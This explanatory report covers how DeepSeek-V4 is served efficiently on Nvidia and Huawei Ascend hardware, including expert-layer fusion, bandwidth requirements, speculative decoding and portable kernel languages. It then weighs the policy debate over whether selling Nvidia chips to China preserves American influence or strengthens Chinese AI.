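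MegaMoE avoids this by dividing the experts on each chip into small groups, called waves. The chip starts computing a wave as soon as its tokens have arrived. Meanwhile, the links deliver the tokens for the next wave and carry away the results of experts that have finished. Only the dispatch of the first wave and the combine of the last do not overlap with computation.

DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports that it was 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong baselines without fusion. The speedup reached 1.96 times in work where delay matters most, such as running agents that need fast replies. Overlapping two activities can at most double the speed, so 1.96 is close to the limit.

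DeepSeek gives a single range for both vendors' chips, so the result doesn't show whether Nvidia or Huawei gains more. The speedup also depends on the baseline, and in the example full overlap is only 1.28 times as fast as the paired schedule. The figures probably describe the expert layers alone. If those layers took half of a decode step, making them 1.6 times as fast would speed up the whole step by only 23%.

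### How fast the links need to be

Communication stays hidden only if it takes no longer than computation. Let *h* be the length of a token's vector and *d* the width of an expert. An expert has three matrices with *h* × *d* parameters each, so at two operations per parameter one token takes 6*hd* operations. Dispatch sends *h* numbers at one byte each and combine returns *h* numbers at two bytes each, which makes 3*h* bytes. If *C* is the chip's arithmetic speed and *B* the bandwidth of its links, the condition is:

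*C* ÷ *B* ≤ 6*hd* ÷ 3*h* = 2*d*

V4-Pro's experts are 3,072 wide, so a chip can do up to 6,144 operations in the time its links take to carry one byte. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FP8 operations a second (1 PFLOP/s) therefore needs links that carry about 163 gigabytes a second.

Widening the experts makes communication easier to hide behind computation, because it adds arithmetic without adding traffic. Shortening the vector sent to each expert, as Nvidia did in its LatentMoE design, doesn't have this effect, because it reduces traffic and arithmetic by the same factor.

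The table compares the requirement with the links from earlier sections. It uses compute speeds of about 2 PFLOP/s for the H800 and about 5 PFLOP/s for a Blackwell chip. The Blackwell figure is half the FP4 speed that Elango and colleagues assumed.

| Chip and link | Link speed needed | Link speed available, each way |
|---|---|---|
| H800, between servers | About 325 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| H800, within a server | About 325 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
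| Blackwell, within an NVL72 | About 815 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The NVL72's links are barely fast enough to keep up with its arithmetic, and the H800's are too slow even inside one server. The Ascend 950DT, at about 1 PFLOP/s, could work with the H800's reduced link bandwidth because its slower arithmetic leaves more time for each transfer. Huawei should find that bandwidth easy to provide, since links are its strength.

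These are all peak figures, and decode often needs less bandwidth. One V4-Pro expert is 33 megabytes in FP4, which the 950DT reads in about 8 microseconds. If 32 tokens need that expert, reading its weights takes longer than the arithmetic, and links of about 83 gigabytes a second could send the tokens in that time. But latency also matters when messages are this small. MegaMoE has each chip fetch tokens from the others because DeepSeek found that notifying a chip of every small delivery took too long.

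Elango and colleagues found that communication took several times as long as arithmetic on an NVL72. They assumed FP4 arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and a model with narrower experts. If V4-Pro used FP4 for both sides of each multiplication, a Blackwell chip would need more than 1,600 gigabytes a second of bandwidth to hide its communication behind arithmetic.

### Spreading the work over many machines

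Expert parallelism gives each expert more memory bandwidth, but the chips have to wait for one another at every layer. If the experts on one chip receive 50% more tokens than average and arithmetic is the bottleneck, the whole group takes 50% longer. Operators put busy experts on different chips or keep several copies of them. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which describes a deployment on 96 H100s, lists such imbalances and irregular traffic among the method's main difficulties.

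The best group size depends on the hardware. On Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, engineers improved V4-Pro's decode performance by increasing the group size from eight chips to 16, according to Shan and colleagues. On B300 servers, which join only eight chips with fast links, groups of four worked better than groups of eight.

Operators also run prefill and decode on separate machines, because the two stages slow each other down when they share a chip. The 8,000-token prompt in the earlier example occupies the chip for 0.64 seconds, enough time for 64 decode steps, and other users' answers would pause until it finished. The engine can process the prompt in smaller chunks, but each chunk still slows the decode steps around it. With separate machines, an operator can also buy different chips for each stage, as Huawei intends with the 950PR and 950DT, and change the ratio of prefill to decode chips as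 prompts grow longer.

Separating prefill from decode adds a delay while the KV cache is transferred, which V4's compact cache greatly shortens. For a million tokens, V4-Pro's five gigabytes would take 0.1 seconds over a link of 50 gigabytes a second, while the 250 gigabytes of the conventional design would take five seconds.

The same arrangement works on Ascend. vLLM's *Prefill-Decode Disaggregation (DeepSeek)* explains how to set up four Huawei servers, two for prefill and two for decode. SGLang's Ascend instructions use the engine's general options for drafting tokens, spreading experts and separating prefill from decode. They name Ascend software for attention and for moving the cache. An operator who knows the engine can keep most of its settings, even though it runs different code on Ascend.

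vLLM (2026) introduced an experimental plug-in for Nvidia and Ascend chips that goes further and runs attention and the experts as separate services. Attention has to reread every user's cache, while the experts need many tokens at once, so an operator may want to expand one without the other. Tokens then have to travel between the two services at every layer, which adds traffic.

SGLang can also move some of the cache to the server's ordinary memory. Compressed sparse attention uses only a small fraction of its cache entries at each step, so SGLang keeps the ones in use on the chip and fetches others when the indexer selects them. LMSYS reports up to three times the throughput with long contexts. The method doesn't help with heavily compressed attention, which reads every entry at every step.

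### Drafting several tokens at once

DeepSeek-V3 has a small extra module that predicts one token ahead, a form of speculative decoding known as multi-token prediction. V4 has the same kind of module, and a serving engine can use it to predict several tokens in a row. The main model then checks these predictions in one step, accepts those before the first mistake and adds one token of its own.

If every guess has the same chance *p* of being right, three guesses yield an average of 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ tokens per step. If *p* is 85%, about the rate DeepSeek reported for V3's single guess, the average would be 3.2. LMSYS measured about 2.5 with V4 and SGLang, which corresponds to a *p* of roughly 69%. Later guesses tend to be less accurate because they build on earlier ones, and accuracy also varies with the text.

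Software affects the result too. When LMSYS compared a rival engine with its own, it found that the rival accepted only about 1.19 tokens per step from three guesses with V4-Pro. LMSYS suspected that the rival's drafting wasn't working properly but did not investigate.

Checking guesses adds little time only while the chip has spare arithmetic capacity. In the earlier batching example, 25 users with three guesses each require the chip to process 100 tokens per step. The step still takes 10 milliseconds, so each user receives 250 tokens a second, up from 100. With 125 users, the chip has to process 500 tokens per step, which takes 40 milliseconds. Each user then receives only 62 tokens a second, so drafting makes the service slower. Shan and colleagues saw the same pattern on AMD's MI355X, where drafting helped at high speeds per user but tended to hurt at high total throughput.

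A mixture of experts also reduces the gain for a single user. One token in V4-Pro needs six experts per layer, but four tokens may need up to 24 different ones, so the chip has to read more weights to check four tokens than to process one.

The number of accepted tokens depends on the text, so Huawei publishes the time per decode step and lets customers multiply by their own acceptance rate. Shan and colleagues praise this as a way to make benchmarks comparable.

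### One decode step on the Ascend 950

When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei's CANN team published an optimisation guide and benchmark figures. CANN includes a compiler that arranges a model's operations into a graph, libraries of kernels and communication routines, and a low-level language, Ascend C, for writing new kernels. The compiler assigns operations to streams, queues that can run at the same time if the parts of the chip they need are free. Engineers can also set how many cores each operation gets so that parallel streams don't compete for them.

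The Ascend 950 divides arithmetic between two kinds of core, each running its own program. Matrix cores, which Huawei calls cube cores, do the large multiplications, and vector cores handle number-by-number work such as normalisation and format conversion. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) inferred from timing tests that a 950PR groups one matrix core with two vector cores. Their chip had 28 such groups, and so 56 vector cores. Memory access took 182 nanoseconds with 56 programs running and 391 with 64, which suggests that the extra programs were waiting for a free vector core.

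Shan and colleagues analysed a trace of three decode steps by V4-Flash on the 950DT, with the work split 16 ways. A step runs roughly as follows.

A small Arm processor on the chip plans the attention work. It looks up each conversation's length and cache location, then makes a table that assigns each core its part. It builds the table once per step, and all layers reuse it. The planning takes a tiny fraction of the time and runs entirely alongside other work. An older approach would have sent the planning to the server's main processor and waited for the result.

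In the attention layers, parallel streams prepare the inputs, compress cache entries and run the indexer. The four-to-one compression overlaps entirely with other operations, so it adds no time. The matrix and vector cores then compute attention, following the plan.

For the experts, CANN uses two fused operators, one for dispatch and one for combine, that each handle both communication and computation. The chip computes the shared expert alongside the selected experts without slowing them down. On earlier Ascend chips, the Arm processor also coordinated communication between chips, but the 950 has a dedicated communication engine for this.

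Near the end, the compiler moves the output layer and parts of the last two layers to a separate stream. Shan and colleagues think this lets the software treat the main graph as finished while the remaining work continues.

Most of this has a counterpart on Nvidia's chips:

| Part of the step | Ascend 950 | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Planning attention | Arm processor on the chip | Server's main processor (FlashInfer, a kernel library) or the GPU itself (SGLang) |
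| Large multiplications | Matrix cores | Tensor cores |
| Number-by-number work | Vector cores with their own program | CUDA cores |
| Sending tokens to experts and back | Fused dispatch and combine operators | DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, or MegaMoE |
| Adding up data from several chips | Communication engine | No direct counterpart; processor cores do much of the work |
| Running branches in parallel | Streams | CUDA streams |

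The trace shows that Huawei's engineers had applied the main techniques by the time V4 came out. It gives the order and overlap of the operations, so it cannot show whether the 950DT is faster or slower than an Nvidia chip. The Ascend trace also shows less fusion than MegaMoE, with separate operators for dispatch and combine instead of one kernel for the entire expert layer.

### What a kernel language makes portable

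Writing such kernels directly in CUDA or Ascend C is slow, and they run on only one vendor's chips. Kernel languages let engineers work at a higher level of abstraction. *TileLang* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2025) introduces the language that DeepSeek later used for most of V4's kernels. The language separates a kernel's data flow (which blocks of data go where and what the chip does with them) from the details of running it on particular hardware.

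In one example, a few lines of Python-like code multiply two matrices of 1,024 by 1,024. The programmer divides the result into 64 blocks. For each block, the program copies a strip of each input into the chip's fast memory, multiplies the strips and adds the product to a running total. It does this 32 times, then writes out the block.

The compiler works out the rest:

- which of the chip's threads handles which numbers
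- how to arrange the data in memory so that threads don't block one another
- which hardware instructions to use
- how to fetch the next strip while the chip multiplies the current one

These decisions have a large effect on speed. On Nvidia's RTX 3090, Wang and colleagues list three instructions that can multiply 8-bit numbers, with peak rates of 17.8, 71.2 and 284 trillion operations a second. A kernel using the slowest could reach only a sixteenth of the speed of one using the fastest. The right choice also changes between chip generations. On Nvidia's Ampere chips, the compiler inserts instructions that copy data in the background. On Hopper, it divides the threads into one group that moves data with a dedicated copying unit and another that calculates. The programmer can use the same description of the data flow for both.

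Triton, an older language that also works with blocks, makes nearly all of these decisions automatically. That makes it easier to learn, but Wang and colleagues argue that it also makes it harder for experts to control the memory layout or use unusual number formats. TileLang lets them override the compiler. Neither language is always better. When AMD's engineers tuned V4 for the MI355X, they moved the main attention kernel from a slow PyTorch version to TileLang, and later to Triton.

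Portable code still depends on a lot of chip-specific work. Engineers have to add support for each new chip to the compiler. For matrix multiplication, TileLang uses Nvidia's own library on Nvidia's chips, and a mixture of AMD's library and hand-written code on AMD's. Programmers still choose the block size, and the best size depends on how much fast memory the chip has. An efficient kernel for the Ascend 950 also has to divide its work between matrix and vector cores, and a kernel written for Nvidia's chips doesn't include that division.

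In September 2026, DeepSeek released an Ascend version of TileLang that translates programs into Ascend C instructions. *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (杨, 2026) cites DeepSeek's statement that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a high-performance counterpart on Ascend. A counterpart could be a separate kernel that engineers rewrote or retuned for Huawei's chip, so the statement doesn't mean that the same source code runs well on both kinds of chip.

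On the day of V4's release, the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads announced that its version of TileLang supported DeepSeek's new kernel library, according to GMT8 Press' *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026). The company said its tests covered more than 95% of TileLang's native operators. This coverage suggests that the kernels run correctly on the company's chips, but gives little indication of their speed.

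Large fused kernels are the hardest to port because they depend on the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. SGLang uses DeepSeek's CUDA version of MegaMoE on Blackwell. AMD wrote its own version, which splits the layer into two fused stages, uses 16-bit numbers and requires a particular chip generation and recent software. Moore Threads' *Mega MoE* describes an FP8 version that programs written for DeepSeek's interface can call. For Ascend, PTO ISA's *PTO MegaMoE Dispatch + Combine 融合算子示例* documents a hand-written kernel that overlaps matrix-core and vector-core work one expert at a time. Its developers tested it mainly on systems with the 910B and 910C, and tell users to verify it again before running it on the newer chip generation.

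## The case that tuned models strengthen one chip ecosystem

When engineers tune a model for Nvidia's chips, other owners of those chips can often use the result, while owners of Ascend chips must wait for someone to repeat the work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that this advantage builds on itself and that the United States could lose it to China. He made the case at greatest length in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether America should sell AI chips to China.

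DeepSeek was about to release V4 and had spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's CANN software, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Huang warns DeepSeek running on Huawei chips would be ‘horrible’*. Nvidia's Huang told Patel that if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei's chips first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". He argued that a model optimised for Huawei's architecture would put American hardware at a disadvantage. He feared that open models would run only on a foreign stack while closed ones stayed on the American stack. Because anyone can download an open model, he expected the Chinese stack to spread with such models to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia.

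### The feedback loop

Huang had explained the mechanism a year earlier, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). A platform with more machines in use attracts more developers, whose work makes applications run better on it. More customers then buy the platform, which attracts still more developers. He credits this "positive feedback system" with Nvidia's success. For inference, the loop has four links, and the evidence for them is much better for Nvidia than for Huawei:

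| Link | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in use draw more engineers | Observed, but with other causes at work too | Early signs |
| Their tuning lowers the cost per token | Observed | Observed |
| Cheaper tokens draw more users and model makers | Partly observed | Predicted |
| Developers design new models for that chip | Observed in a few models | Predicted |

Huang told Patel that developers most want a large installed base, so that their software will run on many machines besides their own. He says Nvidia's is several hundred million GPUs, spread across every major cloud. He also thinks developers value a mature platform, because a bug is then more likely to be in their own code than in the software beneath it. Even Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, which rejects his policy, accepts that companies with expertise in CUDA and its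 libraries have a strong reason to stay.

It is harder to establish how many engineers came because of the installed base, since Nvidia was also improving its chips and paying for much of the software. Huang says the company spent 20 years on CUDA and lost money for most of them. The loop therefore needed a long subsidy to start, and Huawei could try to start a similar loop of its own the same way.

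**Tuning and the cost of a token.** Huang says Nvidia assigns an "insane" number of engineers to AI labs, and that their work often makes a lab's model run 1.5, two or three times as fast. He argues that most people can get decent performance from a GPU, but only an expert can push it to its limit. These are his own figures, and he doesn't say how well the labs had tuned their software beforehand. But DeepSeek measured similar gains from fusing its expert layers, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, which makes his figures believable. If the rent on a chip stays the same, doubling its output halves the cost per token.

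Only some of this work strengthens the wider ecosystem. A faster kernel in SGLang or vLLM helps every operator with the right chip. A kernel in a lab's private code helps only that lab, though it still gives the lab a reason to keep buying the same chips.

Huang also argues that the stack matters more than the transistors. He says that between Hopper and Blackwell, the transistors improved by about 75% and the whole system by a factor of 50, which leaves a factor of almost 29 for everything else. SemiAnalysis measured a similar overall gain at one speed per user. But much of that factor of 29 also came from hardware, so it greatly overstates what software tuning could do alone.

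In a July 2026 interview with Axios, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, Huang argued that cheap open models increase demand for computing by bringing AI to more people and businesses. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said. But a cheap model increases demand for every chip that runs it well. The extra demand favours one vendor only if the model is cheaper to run on that vendor's chips and operators are free to choose chips based on cost.

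AI developers sometimes choose chips for reasons other than tuning. Anthropic runs its models largely on Google's and Amazon's chips, and Huang says this is because both companies invested billions in Anthropic when Nvidia wasn't in a position to. Even by his account, financing influenced that choice more than tuning did.

**New models for the same chip.** When Patel asked for evidence that switching chips was hard, Huang said that developers create models on Nvidia's stack and that the models run best there. DeepSeek-V3, which limits routing to suit the H800, is a good example, as is Nvidia's own LatentMoE design. Huawei has no equally clear case, because DeepSeek-V4's design suits several vendors' chips. A leading model that suits Huawei's Ascend chips and runs poorly on Nvidia's has been predicted but has not yet appeared.

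Huang's argument is more persuasive for customers without their own kernel engineers. American labs run their models on several vendors' chips, but he points out that "a lot of work has to go into it". A company in the Middle East or Africa that downloads an open model may run it without further tuning. For that company, the chip that runs the model best on the first day has an advantage, even if an expert could later make the model run faster on another chip.

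### How tuning can cancel out a faster chip

A chip's delivered speed is its peak speed times the share of that peak that the software uses. A chip with half its rival's peak speed therefore delivers the same speed if its software uses twice the share.

In an invented example, chip A could produce at most 10,000 tokens a second with a certain model, and chip B at most 5,000. Both rent for $2 an hour. Without special tuning, the software uses 30% of either chip's peak, and tuning raises this to 60%:

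| Chip and software | Share of peak used | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, tuned | 60% | 6,000 | 9 cents |
| A, untuned | 30% | 3,000 | 19 cents |
| B, tuned | 60% | 3,000 | 19 cents |
| B, untuned | 30% | 1,500 | 37 cents |

A delivers four times as many tokens as B if engineers tune the model only for A, but the same number if they tune it only for B. In the second case, if B rents for $1.50 an hour, a million tokens on B cost 14 cents, which makes B the cheaper choice. Huang fears this situation, with Nvidia as A.

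The assumptions are plausible for decode. A doubling is within the range of gains that Huang claims for Nvidia's engineers, and the Ascend 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300. Prefill is much less favourable to Huawei because the 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's FP4 arithmetic speed. It could match the B300 in prefill only if the B300 used less than about 14% of its own peak. The tie in the example also ends once somebody tunes the model for A, which then regains its two-to-one lead.

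### Why Huang wants to sell chips to China

Huang concludes that the United States should let Nvidia compete in China, so that Chinese developers keep building their models for American hardware. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and the country contributes more open models than any other. He told Patel that those models were built on Nvidia's stack. As long as their developers have Nvidia chips, he expects the models to work best on American hardware wherever people use them.

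He thinks that if the chips were withheld, Chinese developers would turn to Huawei, because "you'll take the only choice you have", and every model they tuned for Ascend would then strengthen Huawei's loop. Patel doubted that Huawei could fill the gap or that its lead in tuning would last.

Huang responds to the second doubt that computing platforms are much harder to change than products such as cars. He cites x86 and Arm, the two main families of ordinary processors, which have kept their customers because moving software takes so much time and effort. He also blames restrictive policy for pushing American telecoms companies out of most of the world market, and expects the same to happen with AI chips.

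DeepSeek already works with both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, so selling Nvidia chips to Chinese labs would not necessarily stop them from working on Huawei's Ascend. Huang's side can more realistically hope that labs would still make the first and best version of each model for Nvidia's chips, and the Huawei version later.

*What Nvidia's CEO told Fortune about China* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Huang wants American companies to get "the best, the soonest and the most", so he does not propose to sell China everything. But holding back the best chips weakens the link between sales and tuning. The H20 and H200, which Washington has at various times let Nvidia sell to China, belong to the older Hopper generation. Developers who tune for Hopper stay within CUDA, but some of their work needs redoing for newer chips. DeepSeek's kernels, for example, use a different format for scale factors on Hopper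 than on Blackwell. American customers with the latest chips would therefore get only part of the benefit of tuning done on Hopper.

Nvidia has a large commercial interest in Huang's conclusion. He estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year in 2025 and says Nvidia's share of it has fallen from 95% to zero.

### Support in Washington and beyond

ChinaTalk's *H20 Drama* separates two arguments for selling American chips to China. The first is that the sales take customers from Huawei and so slow the growth of China's chip industry, and the second is that they keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Only the second depends on tuning. Trump administration officials have used both arguments since July 2025, when they decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20.

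Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the second argument most bluntly when he said the aim was to sell China only Nvidia's "fourth best" chips, but enough of them to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). In December 2025, President Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200. According to Lutnick's account, Huang had argued for the sales by telling Trump that developers who got used to Chinese technology would gain expertise that could eventually challenge American leadership (Gill, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump*). Huang reportedly added that developers on American systems would stay partly dependent on the United States.

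Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was more concerned with standards. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said he didn't want Huawei to have "a digital Belt and Road", comparing the spread of its technology to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025) quotes his hope that sales would make Nvidia's chips "the bellwether for Chinese technology". When Beijing urged companies not to buy the H20, Bessent took it as a sign that China feared this outcome.

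David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, relied more on the first argument. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), he defended H20 sales as a way to limit Huawei's share of the global market. In an interview on Dailymotion, a supporter of the administration's policy proposed judging the whole AI race by market share. He said the United States would have won if the American stack had 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models did. He compared chips to app stores, which do best when they have the most apps. But a high market share would be weak evidence that tuning had decided the race, because a vendor can also win customers by having more or better chips to sell.

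The plan for the H200 combined the two arguments. Semafor reports that the administration meant to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the newest technology, "hooked" on American chips and distracted from developing their own. The chips have to be good enough for Chinese developers to prefer them to Huawei's, but better chips also help Chinese AI more.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, told Huang that he agreed with letting Nvidia back into China. He thought it "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while allowing China to buy chipmaking equipment. He also saw a Chinese alternative as the real long-term threat to CUDA, and Huang agreed.

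Officials soon lost confidence in the plan. Within days of Trump's decision on the H200, Sacks said China was "rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg Government, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes an American escalation against China's access to AI technology, including a new Commerce Department rule on 19 November 2026.

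Huang has since put his case more cautiously. *黄仁勋呼吁支持发展开源人工智能模型* (Liu, 2026) reports that he told a closed House hearing on 1 December that AI infrastructure based on American technology creates opportunities for American models and companies and strengthens the government's influence, but that national security must set the limits. Two days later, in written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, he again argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not ask for permission to sell to China, and said Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose.

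## The case that chip supply and performance matter more than tuning

At Huang's Senate hearing, the committee's leaders from both parties were hostile to selling advanced chips to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that the AI race was "not simply about market share" and that any door through which such chips reach China "must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit.

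Analysts who support export controls on chips argue that if a model comes out on Huawei's chips first, engineers can soon tune it for Nvidia's. They also argue that a country's supply of computing power determines how many advanced models it can train and how widely it can use them. They conclude that each chip sold to China does more to strengthen Chinese AI than to preserve American influence.

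### Why a Huawei-first model might not matter

When Huang warned about a DeepSeek model coming out on Huawei's chips first, Dwarkesh Patel asked why that would be so bad. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on any AI chip. American labs such as Anthropic already use several vendors' chips, and the largest cloud companies can afford to write their own kernels.

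Patel expects Nvidia's engineers to retune any important model that starts out on Huawei's chips. A finished model's dimensions are hard to change, so if they suited Nvidia's chips badly, the engineers could distil the model, which means training a new one with better dimensions to imitate it. This would take another training run. Huang objected that AI is "more than kernel optimization", but said Nvidia would do its best.

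To help Huawei sell chips abroad, tuning would also have to make up for the performance gap between its chips and Nvidia's. Patel expects Nvidia to move to a 1.6-nanometre manufacturing process while Huawei remains at 7 nanometres, with larger and less efficient transistors. McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. If software used 60% of a Huawei chip's peak performance, an Nvidia chip five times as powerful would match it at 12% of its own peak, and one 17 times as powerful would match it at about 3.5%.

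Those ratios compare arithmetic speed, so they apply more to prefill than to decode, where Huawei's disadvantage is smaller. They also leave out price, which could still favour Huawei.

Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that switching chips usually loses only a moderate amount of efficiency. He expects porting to get easier as AI systems do more of the work. Huang had raised the case of customers without kernel engineers, and Mowshowitz replies that they will benefit when somebody else ports the model. This is plausible for open models, whose kernels are often shared through vLLM or SGLang, but the port comes too late for customers who choose their chips before it is ready.

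Anthropic's example shows that a rich lab can port its own models, but not how much engineering time the work took or how much speed the models lost.

### The argument from quantity

Huang told Patel that China already has enough computing power for anything the United States fears. It can link more of its older chips together, he said, and it has fully powered data centres standing empty. Patel replied that more computing power always helps, because it can be used to train a better model or run more copies of one, and that a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. The number of copies a country can run depends on its inference capacity, so chip supply would matter even if both countries had equally good models.

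In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, economics writer Smith (2026) calls Huang's position incoherent. Smith says he can't judge the technical claim about linking older chips, but asks why, if it were true, AI companies would pay so much for Nvidia's chips and why China would need them. Several critics whom Mowshowitz quotes also used the empty data centres as evidence against Huang's position. They argued that if China has spare buildings and electricity, it lacks chips and could put imported ones to work at once.

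Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates how unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 would change the American lead. The figures cover only computing power from chips produced in 2026:

| Format American labs use on Blackwell | US lead with no exports or smuggling | US lead with unlimited H200 sales |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 21 times | 1.3 to 4.0 times |
| FP4 | 49 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

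The lead is larger with FP4 because Blackwell chips have circuits for FP4 arithmetic and the H200 does not. The range in the last column depends mainly on how many chips China would buy. That column also assumes some smuggling of Blackwell chips, so legal sales don't account for the whole drop.

The Institute for Progress finds that the H200, an older and cheaper chip, offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, which belongs to the newer Blackwell generation. It estimates that the two generations are nearly equal in cost for many inference jobs, and that Blackwell is up to five times better for the jobs that suit it most. These estimates may overrate the H200, because SemiAnalysis measured a much larger gap per chip between the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system, and the H100, a close relative of the H200.

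McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, uses Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans to compare their output. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, which he considers a very aggressive assumption, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Getting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would add about 9%, bringing China's supply from the two companies to about 13% of Nvidia's output.

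As a rough comparison, if tuning tripled the output of every Huawei chip, in line with the largest gains Huang claims for Nvidia's engineers, the 4 units would do the work of 12. That is still slightly less than the 13 units China would have with the H200s and no extra tuning.

Unlike a faster kernel for one model, extra computing power also supports research. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models. It argues that a national lead compounds, because more chips lead to better products, which earn more revenue to spend on research. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that finding clever algorithms also takes computing power, in response to Huang's claim that Chinese researchers use such algorithms to make up for scarce chips.

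Selling chips to China could also reduce the supply elsewhere. Hopper and Blackwell chips use much of the same high-bandwidth memory and factory capacity. The Institute for Progress warns that when these are scarce, each H200 (a Hopper chip) made for China leaves less of them to make Blackwell chips for America and its allies.

### Why the next few years matter most

Patel accepts that China may eventually out-manufacture everyone, but he worries about the "few critical years" before then, when he expects AI models to become capable of serious cyberattacks. At the time of the interview, Anthropic was holding back the general release of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, so that American companies could fix their software first. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, he argued, American companies would not have had that time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford,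 in a reply Mowshowitz reproduces, says that keeping a lead of even 12 to 18 months through this period is the whole point of controls.

A chip sold to China adds to the country's computing power as soon as a data centre switches it on, but any influence America gains by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA would take years to build up. That is too late if the decisive period is short. Huang replied that if the next few years are critical, the world's models should be built on American technology during those years. Patel asked how that would stop a Chinese model from attacking American software, and Huang said there was "no guarantee either way".

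In *America's chip export controls are working* (January 2026), Smith gives a different reason to protect the lead. He thinks China is less likely to attack Taiwan or Japan while it fears that superior American AI could decide a war. If America could delay a war by another five or ten years, he argues, China might by then have a less aggressive leader or an older population less willing to fight. He admits that nobody knows exactly how armed forces will use language models, so this argument depends more on China's uncertainty than on any known weapon.

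The technology investor Sriram Krishnan suggested that people's reactions to the interview depended on whether they expected labs to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human mental work) within a few years. Mowshowitz agrees that this matters a great deal, but he thinks Huang's case fails even if AI remains an ordinary technology, because computing power would still drive economic growth and military strength.

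### Would sales keep China dependent?

The case for selling chips to Chinese developers depends on those developers finding it hard to switch later. Just Security compares an AI chip to a generator, because the maker can't control what the owner powers with it and the owner can replace it later. A power company, by contrast, keeps control of the supply. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on Nvidia's GPUs early on, then moved most of their work to other chips without political pressure. Chinese labs with strong encouragement from Beijing could probably do the same. Patel adds that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without preventing the rise of Chinese rivals.

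But if CUDA is easy to leave, Chinese labs can also move to Huawei as soon as it has enough good chips, whether or not America sells them American chips. Software would then do little to preserve the American lead, which would depend almost entirely on China's shortage of chips. Wildeford, by contrast, considers the difficulty of leaving a computing platform Huang's best argument, but says the world already depends on CUDA and that selling chips to China would not deepen this dependence.

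Another reply is that Beijing wants self-reliance whatever Washington sells, regardless of how portable software is. Smith quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch, who expects Chinese companies to train models on Nvidia's chips while they invest in Huawei's, then drop Nvidia once Huawei's are good enough. Smith adds that American officials undermined their own plan by announcing that they wanted China "hooked". In *AI and the American Dream*, his Senate testimony, Feith (2026) noted that China had built up its high-speed rail, solar and battery industries without being pushed by comparable American controls. He argued that looser controls on chips would "subsidize" self-reliance instead of preventing it.

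Nvidia's sales to China would also take few customers from Huawei as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Mowshowitz expects Beijing to restrict those sales if they ever threaten Huawei. On this argument, American chips would add to China's supply without slowing the growth of its chip industry.

China's handling of the H200 supports the point about Beijing's priorities. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that American regulators approved sales of the chip to ten Chinese companies, but that by mid-May 2026 Chinese authorities had not let them buy any. The paper compares this with China's long exclusion of Visa and Mastercard, during which the domestic network UnionPay grew strong enough to compete with them.

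The refusal also weakens the argument from quantity, because the estimates of how far H200 sales would narrow the American lead depend on China buying the chips. Beijing's position could change, though. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a camp in China that wants to buy the best foreign chips to speed up AI development. Feith suggests that some officials may be holding out for Blackwell, or that Chinese companies may already get better chips by smuggling or through foreign data centres.

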